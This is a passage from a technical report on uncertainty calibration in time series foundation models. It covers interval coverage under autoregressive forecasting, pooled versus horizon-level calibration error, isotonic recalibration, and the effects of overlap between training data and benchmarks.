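Forecasts of 256 steps were less reliable. Many models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, so to forecast further, they take their own forecasts as input. If a model feeds back only its median forecast, it discards the accumulated uncertainty. When a random walk is forecast in blocks of 64 steps this way, the interval at step 65 should be about eight times as wide as at step 1, but it would be only as wide as at step 1. A nominal 80% interval would then cover about 13% of outcomes at step 65 and 64% at step 128.

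Other methods continue from each quantile separately or from 100 randomly drawn paths. Adler and colleagues found that every model that fed its forecasts back still under-covered. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, coverage from the quantile method was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Random paths and longer blocks reduced the under-coverage. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding anything back, showed no significant bias in either direction.

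### How pooling hides errors

The calibration error depends on how researchers group the forecasts. In this invented example, the table gives the share of outcomes below a model's 90% quantile.

| Horizon | Low forecasts | High forecasts | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 98% | 88% | 93% |
| One week | 92% | 82% | 87% |

Pooled over all forecasts, the share is exactly 90%, so the pooled error is zero. Each horizon on its own is off by 3 points. Splitting each horizon by the size of the forecast gives errors of 8, 2, 2 and 8 points, and their average of 5 points is the quantile-conditioned error. Splitting forecasts can never reduce the average error, so each of these three errors is always at least as large as the one before it.

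*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* applies all three measures to 14 models on 55 GIFT-Eval datasets, counting each frequency of the same data as a separate dataset. The table below gives average errors for seven of the models, in percentage points. The last column shows how much the pooled error changed after the correction described below, on the 42 datasets with enough forecasts to test it.

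| Model | Pooled | Per horizon | Quantile-conditioned | Pooled error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | −16% |
| Moirai-MoE-Base | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.0 | −20% |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | −21% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | −40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | −51% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | −62% |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | −58% |

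Sundial's nominal 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The other models look much more alike on the stricter measures than on the pooled one. Roughly half of the increase from per-horizon to quantile-conditioned error is due to chance, because coverage in small groups is noisy. That increase was still statistically significant for 65% of the model and dataset pairs tested, and the increase from pooled to per-horizon error was significant for 82%.

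Meyer and colleagues compared the coverage of 80% intervals on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks. Coverage was 79.8% for t0-alpha, 79.4% for TiRex, 78.3% for Toto and 74.4% for Chronos-2. These figures are also pooled over horizons, so they may hide the same kinds of errors.

### Relabelling the quantiles

Isotonic recalibration corrects a model's quantiles without retraining the model. If 18% of past outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantile, the forecaster relabels that quantile as the 18% quantile and uses a lower one as the new 10% quantile. Like conformal prediction, this method relies on past forecasts being a good guide to future ones.

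For most datasets, the researchers fitted the correction to the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest. The correction reduced the per-horizon error for 62% of the model and dataset pairs, with the largest reductions where calibration had been worst. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

On average, the pooled error fell by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The pooled error fell by 67% when the correction was fitted to randomly chosen forecasts instead of the earliest ones, so calibration probably changes over time. Planners have only past forecasts to fit to, so they should expect the smaller reduction.

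A single relabelling also moves every horizon in the same direction, so in the invented example, lowering the quantile would help at one day and hurt at one week. The study proves that no single relabelling can bring the per-horizon error below half the original gap between per-horizon and pooled error, which is 1.5 points in the example.

### Horizon, seasonality and other characteristics

The evidence is clearest for the forecast horizon, with larger errors in longer forecasts. On 21 datasets with short, medium and long tasks, the average pooled error was 5.6 points for forecasts of about 49 steps and 9.7 points for forecasts of about 737 steps. The error at the worst single step rose from 13 to 30 points.

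Seasonality can cause coverage errors that don't show up in an average over the day. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled coverage error of only 0.8 points, but its coverage varied with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 points. Recalibration slightly increased the per-horizon error. Someone planning for the morning rush would need to check coverage at that hour.

Calibration can also depend on the level of the forecast. When Moirai-Base made its highest forecasts of daily electricity use, 17% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When it made its lowest forecasts, 14% exceeded its 90% quantile. The model's forecasts were too extreme in both directions, and this pattern recurred across several models and datasets.

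Forecasts are harder to judge for series with many zeros, because zeros cause over-coverage even in a perfect forecast. On sales of car parts, 79% of which were zero, Moirai-Large had a pooled error of 3.8 points and a quantile-conditioned error of 23.9 points, but much of the larger error comes from this over-coverage.

The effects of frequency and domain are hard to separate. In Adler and colleagues' data, the two worst results came from monthly patents and heart rates measured every second, which are at opposite ends of the frequency range. The patent forecasts also reached more than five years ahead, and a single change in patenting could have affected all 83 series.

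Rare spikes can reduce the coverage of prediction intervals, as they do for electricity prices. In an independent evaluation included in Meyer and colleagues' report, the company Macrocosm tested several models on hourly Texas prices from January 2024 to May 2026. Nominal 80% intervals covered 74% of prices for t0-alpha, 75% for Chronos-2 and 82% for TimesFM-3. The t0 models' intervals contained some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes. TimesFM-2.5 had 81% coverage, but its score for the whole distribution was 21% worse than TimesFM-3's.

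The most systematic comparison for trend and seasonality uses the TIME benchmark. The benchmark, described in *It's TIME*, splits series at the median of features such as strength of trend, strength of seasonality and spectral entropy, and adds a test for stationarity. Meyer and colleagues report that t0-alpha and all the models they compare it with did better on series with strong trends and strong seasonality, but that stationarity made no difference to t0-alpha's score.

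These results measure the error of the median forecast divided by that of the seasonal naive method, not coverage or interval scores. The seasonal naive method lags behind a steady trend, so part of the models' apparent advantage on trending series may come from a weaker baseline. TIME collects quantile forecasts, so researchers could calculate coverage for the same groups. But its data preparation replaces the most extreme outliers with the preceding value, which could make coverage look better than it would be in practice.

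### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

A pretrained model's training data may reveal the values it is tested on, either directly, by including the test series, or indirectly, by including closely related series, such as those from a neighbouring weather station. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists several published comparisons in which the training data included the test series. In one, every pretrained model had been trained on the electricity dataset used to test it.

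Test data leakage could also affect the GIFT-Eval calibration results, because the models could have seen some of the test data during pretraining. The tests are called "zero-shot" only because the models were not fine-tuned on the test datasets.

Estimates of the effect vary. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared Chronos's performance on rain gauges in its training data with its performance on nearby gauges outside that data, over the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they concluded that any advantage from training on a gauge was at most about 5% of the model's loss.

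Yang and colleagues also added copies of series to the training data of several models. The copies began to help after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, while Moirai showed no benefit even after 320. They estimate that Chronos had been trained on each day of the rain records only about once, which may explain the small effect. But they cite an experiment by the GIFT-Eval researchers, who retrained Moirai without their benchmark's training data. The original version, trained on some of that data, scored better on most of the affected datasets, especially at long horizons.

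None of these experiments measured coverage. Overlap could make intervals look better calibrated than they are if a model learns to give narrow intervals for series it has memorized and then gives similarly narrow ones for new series. Adler and colleagues' results are evidence against a large effect, though weak evidence because the models they compared differ in many other ways. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had trained on M5 data, yet their calibration errors on M5 sales were 4.5 and 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for the three models that had not.

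Testing on newer data rules out direct overlap but can introduce other differences. Meyer and colleagues used t0-alpha to forecast electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, for late 2014, which was in the model's training data, and late 2024, which was not. With about three weeks of history, the model's error was 44% of the seasonal naive error in 2014 and 62% in 2024. Overlap may explain some of this change, but demand may also have become harder to predict. In the rain gauge study, the newer data were easier to forecast, and the difference between older and newer data was about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges.

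Comparing models on the same new data is safer. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) does this by using continuously updated public data and scoring forecasts only on future values. TIME uses 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, but these are now public, so developers could train later models on them.
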